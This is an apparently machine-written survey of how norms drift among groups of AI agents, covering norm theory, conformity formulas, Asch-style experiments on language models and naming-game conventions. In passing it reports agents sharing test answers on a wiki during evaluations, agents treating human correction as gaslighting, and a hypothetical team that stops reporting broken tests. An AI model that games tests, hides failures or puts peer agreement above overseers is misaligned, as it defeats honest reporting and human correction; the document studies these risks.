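# Norm drift when AI agents seek approval from other AI agents

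## Norms, approval and drift among AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools, messages or files. For example, it may read through a company's code, change it, run the tests, message another agent about the result and resume work the next morning from its own notes. The people who deploy agents give them norms, such as reporting what failed, leaving other people's files alone and asking before spending money. In a group, each agent also sees what the other agents do and what they accept, praise or reject, which can reinforce the norms people gave it or conflict with them. Norm drift is a lasting shift in a group's norms away from the ones people endorsed, without a decision by an overseer (a person or institution responsible for checking and correcting the agents).

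### Where agents meet

Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* follows the AI Village, a public experiment in which 27 agents from different companies work eight hours a day on common goals through a group chat, email, Google Docs and the code platform GitHub. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a two-week attempt in February 2026 to break a smaller group of agents. These agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging. Each agent could rewrite the files containing its operating instructions, so a practice it picked up in conversation could outlast that conversation. Among the failures, the team documented unsafe practices spreading from one agent to another.

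In other settings, an agent's only contact with another model is receiving its verdict on the agent's work. Kozobarich reports that large AI companies are starting to build in grading by separate models. An AI reviewer that accepts or rejects a code change has the same role.

The most public meeting place is Moltbook, a Reddit-style social network that Matt Schlicht launched in January 2026 exclusively for AI agents and that Meta bought in March. Agents post, comment and vote in topic communities ("submolts") and earn a reputation score called karma. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) repeats the homepage's count of more than 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments, and describes posting as a sideline to the agents' work as assistants and programmers. The agent count overstates the number of independent participants. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found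 in February that 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, and a journalist showed that a person could post there directly. The top tenth of posts drew 96.64% of all upvotes, according to earlier work cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026). Moltbook is therefore good evidence that agents exchange approval in public, but weak evidence of what a large population of independent agents would do.

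### What makes a rule a norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives the definition that most of this subject leans on. In *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*, a behavioural rule R is a social norm in a population, for a given type of situation, if enough members meet two conditions:

1. They know that R exists and applies to the situation.
2. They prefer to follow R, provided that they believe enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some members also need to believe that the others may reward or punish them.

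Someone follows R as a norm only if they would stop after learning that nobody else follows it, or that nobody minds whether they do. Because the preference to follow R is conditional, a norm can exist in a group that currently ignores it.

Bicchieri puts this in terms of games. Suppose two coding agents can each investigate a broken test or leave it to the other. If each cares only about its own workload, it ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as leaving the test while the other investigates, both investigating, both leaving it, and investigating alone. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and leaving the test is the better choice whatever the other does. For agents that follow a norm of investigating, the ranking becomes both investigating, both leaving the test, leaving it while the other investigates, and investigating alone. If we give these four outcomes illustrative values of 3, 2,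 1 and 0 (Bicchieri ranks the outcomes without measuring them), and the other agent investigates with probability p, then investigating is worth 3p on average and leaving the test is worth p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − p. Investigating is therefore better only if p is above one half.

The new game has two stable outcomes, one in which everybody follows the norm and one in which nobody does. Members' expectations of one another determine which outcome the group reaches. A group can therefore move from the first to the second without any change in its members' preferences, if they stop expecting one another to follow the norm.

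This separates norms from three things that look like them. A habit does not depend on others: people brush their teeth, in Bicchieri's example, whether or not they expect anyone else to. A convention does depend on others, but no one is tempted to break it. It is a shared way of doing something that each member keeps to because the others do, with no alternative better in itself, such as driving on the right or naming files in a certain format. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, adds that a lone deviant from a convention mostly hurts itself, whereas breaking a norm costs the others something, which is why they object. (She grants that the boundaries blur in real life.)

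The third lookalike is a rule written in a prompt. Like a law, it exists because someone wrote it down, whatever the agents expect of one another. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a group's norms can differ from its written rules. The team ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days and put the same bans on theft, violence and arson in each town's constitution, the agents' prompts and the tool descriptions. The ten agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed no crimes. The ten on Gemini 3 Flash committed crimes at a nearly constant rate to the end, and the town running on Grok 4.1 Fast had no survivors after four days. The same rules did not give the five towns the same norms. These figures come from one run per town, though the team repeated each set-up and saw the same broad pattern.

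The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. These rules typically show up in regular behaviour that social sanctions and pressure maintain. Defining norms through expectations instead is more useful for AI agents, because many groups of agents have no real means of punishing a member but may still expect it to follow a rule.

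A language model may not have expectations at all, so "expect" should refer here only to observable behaviour and self-reports, which researchers can measure. Shapira and colleagues use words like "believed" in the same way. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had twelve agents play 20 rounds of a game in which each decides how many of ten tokens to put into a common fund. After every round, each agent privately reported what contribution was typical and what contribution was socially acceptable. Both answers predicted the agent's next contribution. For each token by which the "acceptable" figure exceeded an agent's own contribution, its next contribution rose by about 0.21 tokens; for the "typical" figure, the rise was 0.17. One of the four models, GPT-4o-mini, hardly responded to the "acceptable" figure. All four models were small and dated by late 2026, and the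 agents saw their own earlier answers when choosing, so asking the questions may have produced some of the measured effect.

Agents may not learn norms the way people do. *NormGym* (2026) found that agents in a community with unfamiliar norms learned from their own violations but not from watching others follow or break the norms. An agent may need to receive disapproval itself before it learns a norm.

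### Doing and approving

What others do and what they approve of usually go together, and distinguishing them takes some effort. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) calls what most people do a descriptive norm, and what most people approve or disapprove of an injunctive norm. A descriptive norm influences people because it is evidence that a behavior is probably sensible, while an injunctive norm influences them through the prospect of social reward or punishment.

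Their best-known experiment took place in a hospital car park. The researchers put a handbill on each windscreen and watched whether the 139 returning drivers dropped it on the ground. When the floor was already littered, 41% did, compared with 11% when it was clean. Nearly everyone disapproves of littering, so the injunctive norm was the same in both conditions and only the visible behaviour of others differed. When a passer-by working for the researchers dropped a handbill first, drawing attention to the floor, the gap widened to 54% against 6%. Littering in the clean car park fell from 14% to 6%, whereas simple imitation would have raised it, but this drop was not statistically significant by itself. According to FORRT's *Social Norms*, a later replication confirmed that the state of the surroundings matters but found that even one piece of litter can lead people to break the rule. The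 evidence is therefore stronger for the distinction between what people approve of and what they do than for the claim that a lone offender strengthens the norm.

For AI agents, approval means any signal from another agent or an automated check that an action is acceptable, such as an upvote, a passed review, an "accepted" label or a compliment in the chat. In *Emergence World* it is a vote at the town hall, where proposals pass with 70% in favour. In some of Muralidharan and colleagues' conditions, agents rated one another from −1 to +1, and the ratings affected who could join which group later. Disapproval takes matching forms and is not rare. *MoltNet* (2026) looked at 30 Moltbook communities that had discussed an influx of machine-formatted protocol posts, and found at least one complaint in 21 of them. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that posts with risky instructions were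 more likely than others to draw replies that enforce a norm. Neither result shows that the offending agents changed their behaviour.

Approval encourages agents, but they also tend to take it as evidence. Kozobarich describes how the Village agents, asked to think of tasks for human helpers, turned a scavenger hunt into a worldwide network of buried time capsules with sensors and dashboards within five minutes, calling one another's additions "brilliant". Later they pitched a tool for checking benefits eligibility to the charity Heifer International, received a polite and probably automated rejection, and recorded it as "social proof" that the tool was useful. In a case she takes from *Agents of Chaos*, two agents rightly refused a suspicious request, but both had relied on the same possibly compromised sign of identity and then counted their agreement as a second check.

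However, high approval is not in itself a warning sign. The Claude town, which had no crime, passed its proposals with 98% of votes in favour, well inside the range that Akkil and colleagues associate with rubber-stamping.

### What counts as drift

Several researchers use "drift" for something broader. *Agent Drift* (2026) applies it to departures from the original intent, failing consensus and the appearance of new strategies. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) is about instructions that weaken as they pass through memory and delegation. For example, "do not delete outside auth" becomes "clean up irrelevant files". This can happen to a single agent with a poor memory. Norm drift requires a change in what agents expect of one another, though a garbled instruction may well start it.

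Norm drift starts from a human-endorsed norm, one that the people responsible for the agents have stated or would accept on reflection. Suppose a team of coding agents is instructed to report every broken test. An agent that overlooks one has made an ordinary error, and the norm still holds if a teammate objects and the next report is complete. An agent that hides failures whatever its teammates do is misaligned, but the group has not drifted until the others come to accept the hiding. The norm can also change in a way people would welcome, as when the team stops reporting a test that its owners would gladly retire.

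That last line can be hard to draw. For a charity fundraiser, the Village agents adopted the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians", meaning that donors should rely on official links and public receipts rather than on the agents' good character. Most overseers would approve of that, but the agents then put more work into verification than into finding donors.

Drift can also begin with an error. The Village agents once spent a day searching for a document that did not exist. When humans told them so, they took the correction for gaslighting, and they later wrote a history praising the group for having "chose[n] to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". On another occasion they voted an agent out of a game, learned from an administrator that a technical fault explained its behaviour, and let the vote stand. Two anecdotes do not establish a norm, but both suggest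 that the agents had begun to put their own agreement above human correction.

### Four causes of agreement

Suppose the coding team has now stopped reporting broken tests altogether. Its reports all look alike, and nobody can tell why from the reports alone. There are at least four possible causes, and each would require a different change to get the team reporting broken tests again.

| Cause | Why the agents keep silent | What should bring reporting back |
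|---|---|---|
| Same model | All run on one model, which tends to leave failures out even when it works alone | Replacing the model |
| Copying | Each imitates earlier reports that mention no failures | Hiding the other agents' reports |
| Approval | Reviewers accept clean reports and grumble at the rest | Having reviewers welcome reported failures, with the old reports still in view |
| Shared interest | The whole team scores better when no failure is on record | Scoring the team so that silence earns nothing |

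An easy first test is to have one agent work alone, with the same scoring but no reports or reviews from other agents. If it still keeps silent, copying and approval are not needed to explain the silence, and the model or the scoring is the more likely cause.

In practice, the causes occur together. A clean report that a reviewer has accepted is both an example and a sign of approval, and the reviewer may run on the same model as the author. *Emergence World* only partly separates these causes. Agents in its fifth town, which mixed all four models, behaved differently from agents on the same model in the single-model towns, so their model alone cannot explain their behavior. But mixing the population changed the examples, the votes and the competition for resources at once, so the comparison does not show which of these mattered.

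Muralidharan and colleagues note that the same cooperative behaviour can rest on shared expectations, strategy or imitation. The answers to their private questions may help distinguish imitation from approval-seeking. An agent that merely copies others should be able to say what is typical but have little to say about what others would hold against it, while an agent that seeks approval should be able to answer both. This evidence is only suggestive, because their second question asked what was acceptable rather than what the other agents expected, and the team warns against treating the answers as evidence of what goes on inside a model.

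Of the four causes, approval most obviously can either maintain a norm or weaken it. If the coding agents expect complaints when a failure report is missing, their wish to pass review keeps them reporting failures honestly. If they expect thanks for a report that lists no failures, the same wish leads them to leave failures out, and each such report that passes confirms the expectation. When does mutual approval keep a group to a human-endorsed norm, and when does it lead the group away from it?

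## Copying the majority: conformist bias in people and in AI agents

An agent can pick up a norm by copying what the rest of its group does, even if no one approves or disapproves of anything. Suppose that six of the ten agents in a coding team report broken tests and four leave them out. A new agent joins and has only the ten agents' reports to go on. What happens to the norm depends on how newcomers copy. Researchers in cultural evolution, the study of how behaviour spreads and changes as individuals learn from one another, have worked out how different ways of copying affect a group's behaviour over time.

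### Four ways of copying

Under unbiased copying, the newcomer imitates one agent picked at random, so it has a 60% chance of reporting broken tests. If every newcomer does this, the share of agents who report stays at 60% on average. A newcomer with a conformist bias adopts the majority's behaviour more often than the majority's share of the group would predict, so its chance of reporting is higher than 60%. Both kinds of copying count as conformity in everyday speech, but only the second shows conformist bias. *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences* (Henrich and Boyd, 1998) gives the example of a behaviour that rises from 60% of a population to 65% in the next generation.

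The newcomer can also choose what to copy by looking at who does it. Payoff-based copying means imitating those with higher payoffs, as Molleman, Pen and Weissing (2013) define it in *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour*. Prestige-based copying means imitating those to whom others defer, which helps a learner who cannot yet judge skill. Both can spread useless or harmful habits, because it is often unclear which of a successful person's habits led to the success, so people copy many of them (Henrich and McElreath, 2003, *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*). A coding agent that imitates a colleague whose reports always pass review may copy the habit of leaving out test failures along with the clear formatting.

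### What conformity does to a norm

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published the standard formula for conformist copying in 1985. Let p be the share of agents that follow a norm. Each newcomer looks at three role models drawn at random, and a number D says how strongly it favours the majority among them. Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022), in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, set out the cases:

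| Role models who follow the norm | Probability of this sample | Probability that the newcomer follows the norm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | p³ | 1 |
| 2 | 3p²(1 − p) | 2/3 + D/3 |
| 1 | 3p(1 − p)² | 1/3 − D/3 |
| 0 | (1 − p)³ | 0 |

With D = 0 the newcomer copies in proportion, and with D = 1 it always sides with two against one. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives the share in the next round, p′:

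p′ = p³ + p²(1 − p)(2 + D) + p(1 − p)²(1 − D)

The terms without D add up to p, which leaves

p′ = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The share stops changing when p is 0, 1 or one half. When D is positive, one half is unstable, because even the slightest majority on either side grows. With D = 0.5, a norm that 60% of agents follow rises to 62.4% in the next round (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.024) and to about 91% after eight rounds. If equally conformist agents start with 40% following the norm, its share falls to 37.6% in the next round and to about 9% after eight.

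This formula leaves out any preference for the norm itself. AI agents usually have one, from their training or their instructions. As an illustration, we can add a pull s towards the human-endorsed norm:

change in p = p(1 − p)[s + D(2p − 1)]

The bracket is positive only if p is above (1 − s/D)/2. With s = 0.1 and D = 0.5, this threshold is 40%. A team in which 45% of agents still report broken tests will recover by itself, while a team at 35% will lose the norm, even though every agent in it leans towards reporting. Without conformity (D = 0), the same small pull would restore the norm from any share above zero. With conformity, the norm recovers from any starting point only when s is larger than D. If the pull goes against the norm (s = −0.1), conformity preserves the norm as long as more than 60% follow it, whereas unbiased copiers would abandon it. Conformity favours whatever is common,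 so it helps overseers while their norm has a majority but works against them once that majority is lost.

The formula cannot produce a very steep response around 50%, as *Conformity in mate choice* points out, because a learner who sees only three others will often misjudge which side has the majority. An agent that sees a full list of votes does not have this problem. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* uses a different rule, in which the probability of adopting A is pᶠ/(pᶠ + (1 − p)ᶠ). With f = 2, a share of 60% becomes 69% in one round, and even f = 1.1 eventually brings the share of the more common behaviour to 100%. Both rules assume a choice between two options. For behaviour that varies by degree, such as how much detail a report gives, Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026), in *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*, model conformity as a preference for clusters of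 common opinions. Under many conditions, this model fits data on human decisions better than one based on a pull towards the average.

### When following the majority pays

Following the majority can be a good way to learn. Henrich and McElreath imagine a hunter choosing between a blowgun and a bow, where experience alone leads to the better weapon 60% of the time. A hunter who looks at ten others and adopts the majority's weapon chooses correctly 75% of the time, because ten imperfect judgements are more reliable than one. This works only if the ten made their judgements separately. If they all copied one hunter, their agreement carries no more information than that hunter's choice. Agreement among ten AI agents running on the same model carries more information than one agent's judgement but less than ten separate ones, since the agents are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

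Henrich and Boyd simulated the conditions under which natural selection would favour a conformist bias. The simulated individuals live in an environment with two states, each favouring a different behaviour. They either judge the state for themselves from imperfect cues or copy the previous generation, and their genes determine how much they copy and how strongly they conform when they do. Across 152 simulations, strong conformity evolved under almost all conditions, provided that at least a few individuals migrated between groups. In less stable environments, individuals copied less but still tended to follow the majority when they did copy. With cues that were right 84% of the time, the strength of conformity stayed above 80% of its maximum until the environment was changing in about 40% of generations. Copying fell much sooner, from 67% of learning when the environment changed in 2% of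 generations to 20% when it changed in 30%.

The simulations were partly a response to John Tooby's objection that conformists will keep an outdated behaviour after the environment changes, because the behaviour that now works is rare at first. Conformity was still beneficial in the simulations, but every individual also had some chance to learn directly from the environment. Henrich and McElreath concede that a population of pure conformists would never adapt. For AI agents, the equivalent of a changed environment is an overseer who changes a rule. Few agents follow the new rule at first, so agents that learn mainly from one another's work may keep following the old one.

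*The evolution of similarity-biased social learning* (2025) finds that when subgroups of unequal size need different behaviours, conformity works well for the larger subgroup but gives the smaller one no advantage over unbiased copying. A security reviewer working with nine programmers would be in the smaller subgroup.

Researchers disagree about whether people have a conformist bias. They usually infer it from an S-shaped curve, in which people copy a behaviour less than its share of the population would predict when it is rare, and more when it is common. In *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016) simulated groups of 100 individuals without this bias and still got curves that looked S-shaped, either when everyone copied the same few individuals or when everyone slightly preferred one option. Paul Smaldino and colleagues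 reran the simulations with different assumptions, and the S-shape disappeared or became slight. But Acerbi and colleagues also note that the experiments with convincing evidence of the bias showed participants the whole distribution of choices on a screen, and that attempts to find it in real-life settings had failed.

*Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity* examined whether people wrote or drew on a card after seeing other people's cards. They copied each choice roughly in proportion to how common it was, or more weakly, and slightly preferred writing. Over many rounds, that preference would bring writing to about 80% of cards. A group can therefore become fairly uniform without any conformist bias. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* (2024) predicts that norm reinforcement, rather than conformity, sustains differences between human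 cultures.

### Following for information and for acceptance

The formulas describe how often an agent follows others but not why. In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons. Under informational influence, people follow a group because its members may know something. Under normative influence, they follow it to be accepted or to avoid conflict, even if they think the group is wrong. This distinction resembles the one between descriptive and injunctive norms, but it concerns the follower's reason. The same visible behaviour can exert both kinds of influence. For example, an agent that sees nine clean reports may conclude that there were no failures, or that nobody wants to hear about them.

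Privacy helps to tell these apart, since an answer that nobody will see cannot win acceptance. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether a meeting should choose a banana or an apple to display in the room, a question with no right answer. They assigned each model a private preference, showed it other participants who all wanted the other fruit, and had it vote 120 times under each condition. Four of the six models voted with the majority more often when the ballot carried their name than when it was anonymous. GPT-5.1 voted much the same way with or without its name, but it sided with the majority much more often when the prompt added that the vote would affect a later performance evaluation. To test informational influence, they told the models that the other participants had seen the room's wall colour and lighting,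 and five of the six followed the majority more often. Llama 3.1 8B hardly conformed under any condition.

A preference for apples that comes from a prompt is easy to give up, so the absolute rates at which models gave in are weak evidence about norms that matter. The differences between conditions are more useful. Most of the models gave in more often when their votes were public, and copying alone cannot explain this, because the others' opinions were the same on the named and anonymous ballots.

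### Asch's experiment with AI models

Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s are the classic test of whether people will follow a group that is plainly wrong. Seven to nine confederates of the experimenter said aloud which of three lines matched a reference line, often all choosing the same wrong one, and then the participant answered. Participants gave the same wrong answer about 32% of the time. When one confederate answered correctly, the rate fell to about 5.5%, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026).

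In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) adapted the test for twelve open vision models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. A model saw an image and had to say whether option A or option B matched a reference line, colour or number of dots. The researchers kept only images that the model always got right when alone. They then added wrong answers from earlier "participants" to the prompt and measured the probability that the model would give the wrong answer too. That probability rose with the number of participants in every model. It came close to 100% in some models, while in a few of the larger ones it levelled off after three or four participants, as it does in people.

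Disagreement within the group greatly reduced conformity. In Qwen2.5 32B, the model the team studied most closely, conformity dropped markedly when 20% of the earlier answers were correct and almost vanished when half were. Models followed the group more on harder images (the rank correlation with difficulty was 0.97), but being confident in the right answer did not consistently protect them. Most models also conformed more when the prompt said that others would see their answer, by nearly 20% in Gemma 3 27B. Qwen2.5 32B showed no significant difference, so its conformity looks more like informational influence.

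The test measures how readily a model gives up an answer it can work out for itself. The results do not establish a conformist bias in the strict sense, because when every earlier answer is wrong, an unbiased copier with no view of its own would also be wrong every time. The models also had to reply with a single letter, which left them no room to reason first.

Another problem is that language models have read about Asch. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave three open models a text version of the task with five scripted confederates. When the prompt presented it as a routine group exercise, conformity was at or close to zero in all three. When the prompt said that this was a replication of Asch's experiment, gpt-oss-120B followed the wrong majority 83.3% of the time, often after stating the correct answer. With invented symbols in place of lines, the figure was 39.2%.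 The two Llama models did not conform either way. So gpt-oss-120B may have been acting out the experiment it had been told about. This cannot fully explain the findings of Bellina and colleagues, whose prompts did not name Asch and who found the same pattern with colours and dots. But Bose's results show that a high conformity rate in one set-up may not carry over to another.

The best evidence on current models comes from a less clear-cut task. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to fill in a missing word, 100 times for each of ten sentences. GPT-6 Luna, for example, most often described the destruction of a rainforest as "relentless". Each model then chose among four words, first alone and then after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked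 a word that it chose less often.

With ten other participants, the share of answers that matched the group's word rose by 49 percentage points if it was another word the model had often used by itself. If the model had never used the word, the share rose by 30 points for a word close in meaning to its favourite, 24 for a more distant one and zero for one with a very different meaning. Even one other participant raised the share by 22 points for words the model often used, and going from five participants to ten added little. All six models conformed, with increases for words they often used by themselves ranging from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

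This is reassuring about blatant violations, since a group is unlikely to win an agent over by suddenly proposing something far from the agent's own view. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a series of small, plausible steps, each backed by a few agents, could work better. A coding team might first summarise minor failures, then leave them out, then leave out major ones too. They did not test such a series, and choosing an adjective has no moral weight, so this route to norm drift remains a hypothesis.

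### Copying on a German wiki

In all these experiments, researchers decided what the models saw. In May and June 2026, AI agents copied one another in a place nobody had prepared for them. OpenAI was testing agents on timed questions that required looking up numbers on public statistics websites. Each agent worked for an hour or two in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and remembered nothing afterwards. Some agents found they could edit a few small German wikis from inside the sandbox, and began leaving questions and answers there for others taking the same test. Four independent researchers published the complete edit record in September.

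In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) used this record to compare what each agent wrote with what it could have seen. They analysed 1,201 usernames, or "handles", used to write on at least one page about a test task. The wiki had no index, so an agent could see little more than the page it was editing and a feed of recent edits across the site. It chose where to write, what to call itself and how to word its message.

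When agents added to an existing page that was new to them, 89% of the time they chose one that appeared in the last 100 lines of the feed. An agent's chance of choosing a page rose almost in proportion to the page's share of those lines, with a slope of 0.87, where 1 would be exact proportion. Visibility mattered more than popularity. Among pages with similar numbers of earlier writers, one with ten lines in the feed was about eight times as likely to be chosen as one with a single line. Among equally visible pages, having a few earlier writers roughly doubled the chance, but more writers, up to fifty, did not raise it further.

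Names followed the same pattern. The agents could choose any name, yet their names contained only 256 distinct pieces, such as "Open", "Agent", "Helper" and "Scout", used 4,128 times in all. If a fifth of recent names contained "Scout", about a fifth of new ones did too. The last 30 names predicted a newcomer's name far better than the 30 before them (coefficients of 0.83 and 0.19), and the names of agents who had written on the newcomer's first page predicted it better than the names in the feed (0.64 and 0.37). "Watcher" was common on 17 June and "Scout" on 20 June, for no apparent reason except that other agents had used them first. A simple model in which newcomers copy pieces of recent names and invent a new piece 7% of the time produced 252 distinct pieces, close to the actual 256.

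For wording, the team tracked 17 pairs of competing forms. The slopes were 0.94 for terms coined on the wiki (such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth question), 0.86 for typographic habits and 0.79 for near-synonyms. But even when a page contained only "confirmed", 14% of newcomers wrote "CONFIRMED", and when it contained only "#4", 5% wrote "R4". De Marzo and colleagues interpret this minimum rate as the agent's own habit, which remains whatever the others do. When the most common form on the page differed from the most common form in recent uses elsewhere, agents followed the page 72% of the time.

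These findings fit a straight line. If ρ is the share of form A in view, and μA and μB are the floors for forms A and B, the probability of writing A is

P(A) = μA + (1 − μA − μB)ρ.

The share stops changing only where P(A) equals ρ, which happens at a single point, ρ = μA/(μA + μB). With floors of 5% for A and 4% for B, form A settles at about 56%, whether it starts at 0% or 100%. An early majority therefore gives a form only a temporary advantage under the straight-line rule, whereas an early majority can become permanent under the conformist formula, which has two stable points, at 0 and 1.

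That head start can still outlast the agents' work on a page. If agents see only what the previous group wrote, the distance from the resting point halves after about seven complete changes of group for coined terms and about two for typographic habits, because the two floors add up to 0.09 and 0.28 on average. On a wiki page, old uses stay in view, so by the same rule the distance halves only when the number of uses on the page has grown about 2,200-fold for coined terms or 12-fold for habits. Agents typically wrote on a page for only about an hour. The result was a patchwork of pages, each fairly consistent but different from the next, along with short-lived fashions in names. This persistence also explains why De Marzo and colleagues consider such a population easy to steer, since whoever writes first on a page can set its terms for as long as anyone uses it.

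The record does not include what the agents read, but the text visible to them predicts what they wrote. This is strong evidence of copying for coined terms, because an agent could hardly have come up with them independently. The evidence is weaker for ordinary words, since agents on the same page often had the same task and might have written alike anyway. Handles are also an imperfect count of agents, because an agent could change its name. The study explains the form of the agents' cooperation, but not why they began to share test answers.

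The wiki agents thus copied roughly in proportion, whereas *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes simulated groups that stay locked into positions their members do not favour. This may be partly because the agents had different information about the majority. In an earlier experiment by members of the same team, described in Dolan's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026), each agent received a complete list of the others' current opinions, much like the people who saw everyone's choices on a screen. An agent that comes across a few examples while working has a less exact idea of where the majority lies.

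Nobody has yet tested whether agents copy norms as the wiki agents copied words. If they do, the floors matter most. Suppose that 10% of coding agents would report a broken test even if nobody else did, and 2% would leave it out even if everyone else reported it. Reporting would then settle at 83%, and it would return even after disappearing completely. A rule that exists only in one workplace, such as which file to list the failures in, has no comparable support from the agents' training, so, like the coined terms on the wiki, it depends almost entirely on what the earliest agents happened to write.

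## How groups of agents form conventions that nobody chose

Unlike the agents on the German wiki, agents in some groups have a reason to use the same words. If one coding agent files a report on an unreliable test under "flaky" and another searches for "unstable", the second agent will miss it. Either label would work if every agent used it. The group needs a convention, and one can form without any agent or overseer choosing it.

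### The naming game

The standard model of this process is the naming game, which goes back to work by Luc Steels in 1995. In its simplest version, two agents meet at random at each step, one as the speaker and the other as the hearer. The speaker uses a name it knows, picking at random if it knows several and inventing one if it knows none. If the hearer also knows the name, the two have a match, and both forget all other names. Otherwise, the hearer adds the name to its list. Four coding agents might settle on a label like this:

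| Step | What happens | A knows | B knows | C knows | D knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A invents "flaky" and says it to B | flaky | flaky | – | – |
| 2 | C invents "unstable" and says it to D | flaky | flaky | unstable | unstable |
| 3 | A says "flaky" to C | flaky | flaky | both | unstable |
| 4 | C picks "flaky" at random and says it to B: a match | flaky | flaky | flaky | unstable |
| 5 | B says "flaky" to D | flaky | flaky | flaky | both |
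| 6 | A says "flaky" to D: a match | flaky | flaky | flaky | flaky |

After step 2 the labels were tied, and neither was better. "Flaky" won because A happened to speak to C, and C then happened to pick "flaky". With different luck, the group would have settled on "unstable" just as firmly. Physicists call it symmetry breaking when rules that treat both options alike still lead to only one of them winning.

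A little algebra shows why ties do not last. In a large group, let a be the share of agents that know only "flaky", b the share that know only "unstable", and c the share that know both. Adding up every possible meeting gives the average change over one round, meaning as many meetings as there are agents:

change in a = ac + c² − ab

change in b = bc + c² − ab

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

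change in (a − b) = c(a − b).

The more common label therefore tends to increase its lead as long as some agents know both. If "flaky" leads by four percentage points and half the agents know both labels, its lead grows by about two points in the next round. Small majorities also grew under the conformist formula because agents favoured the majority, but here they grow without any agent having a conformist bias or knowing which label is more common.

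### Language models play the game

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) describes a version for language models in which two agents each chose one of ten letters at the same time. Each gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt listed the agent's last five interactions and didn't mention a wider group, so no agent had any reason to seek agreement with anyone but its current partner.

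Groups of 24 agents agreed on a single letter within 15 rounds when they used Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Groups using the older Llama 2 took longer to agree. Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from the whole alphabet.

If the letters are equally good, each should win about equally often. To test this, the team reduced the choice to Q and M. Agents with no memory chose each letter about half the time, but the groups strongly favoured M. The team calls this collective bias, a group preference that individual members do not show when tested alone.

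They then tested how hard it was to change an established letter. They took a group that had agreed on one letter and added a committed minority of agents that always chose the other. If the minority was large enough, the whole group switched.

| Model | Lone agents choosing M | Groups settling on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
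| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

The evidence for collective bias is very strong for the three Llama models but weak for Claude on this pair of letters, since a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The thresholds are also rough, because they come from ten runs per condition, and only three for Llama 3. Still, they vary far too much for one rule of thumb, such as the 25% found in a well-known experiment with people, to apply to every model. Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q abandoned it without any committed agents.

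An agent can be committed to a label without being an attacker, for example because its instruction file still prescribes last month's label. In a Llama 3 group that had settled on the weaker option, one such agent among 48 would be enough to change the convention.

### How memory creates a bias

Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in Llama 3.1 to how agents respond to their past interactions. After one interaction, an agent that had matched its partner repeated its letter 99.4% of the time, and one that had not matched switched 97.3% of the time. Neither habit favours M, and across all possible histories the agents still chose the two letters about equally often.

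A preference appeared at the third interaction. The table below shows how likely an agent was to choose M after four histories and after the same histories with Q and M swapped. A model that treated the letters alike would average 50% in every row.

| First two interactions | Chance of M | Chance of M with letters swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Q, partner M; then chose M, partner Q | 54.9% | 84.8% | 69.9% |
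| Chose Q, partner M; then chose M, partner M | 100% | 0.4% | 50.2% |
| Chose Q, partner Q; then chose Q, partner M | 93.6% | 15.9% | 54.8% |
| Chose M, partner M; then chose M, partner M | 99.9% | 1.1% | 50.5% |

Overall, agents at this stage chose M 56.3% of the time, 6.3 points above an even split. About five of those points come from the top row, where the agent had failed to match twice and had little reason in its history to prefer either letter. The difference then grows because agents meet M more often, so they match on it more often, and they almost always repeat a letter after a match.

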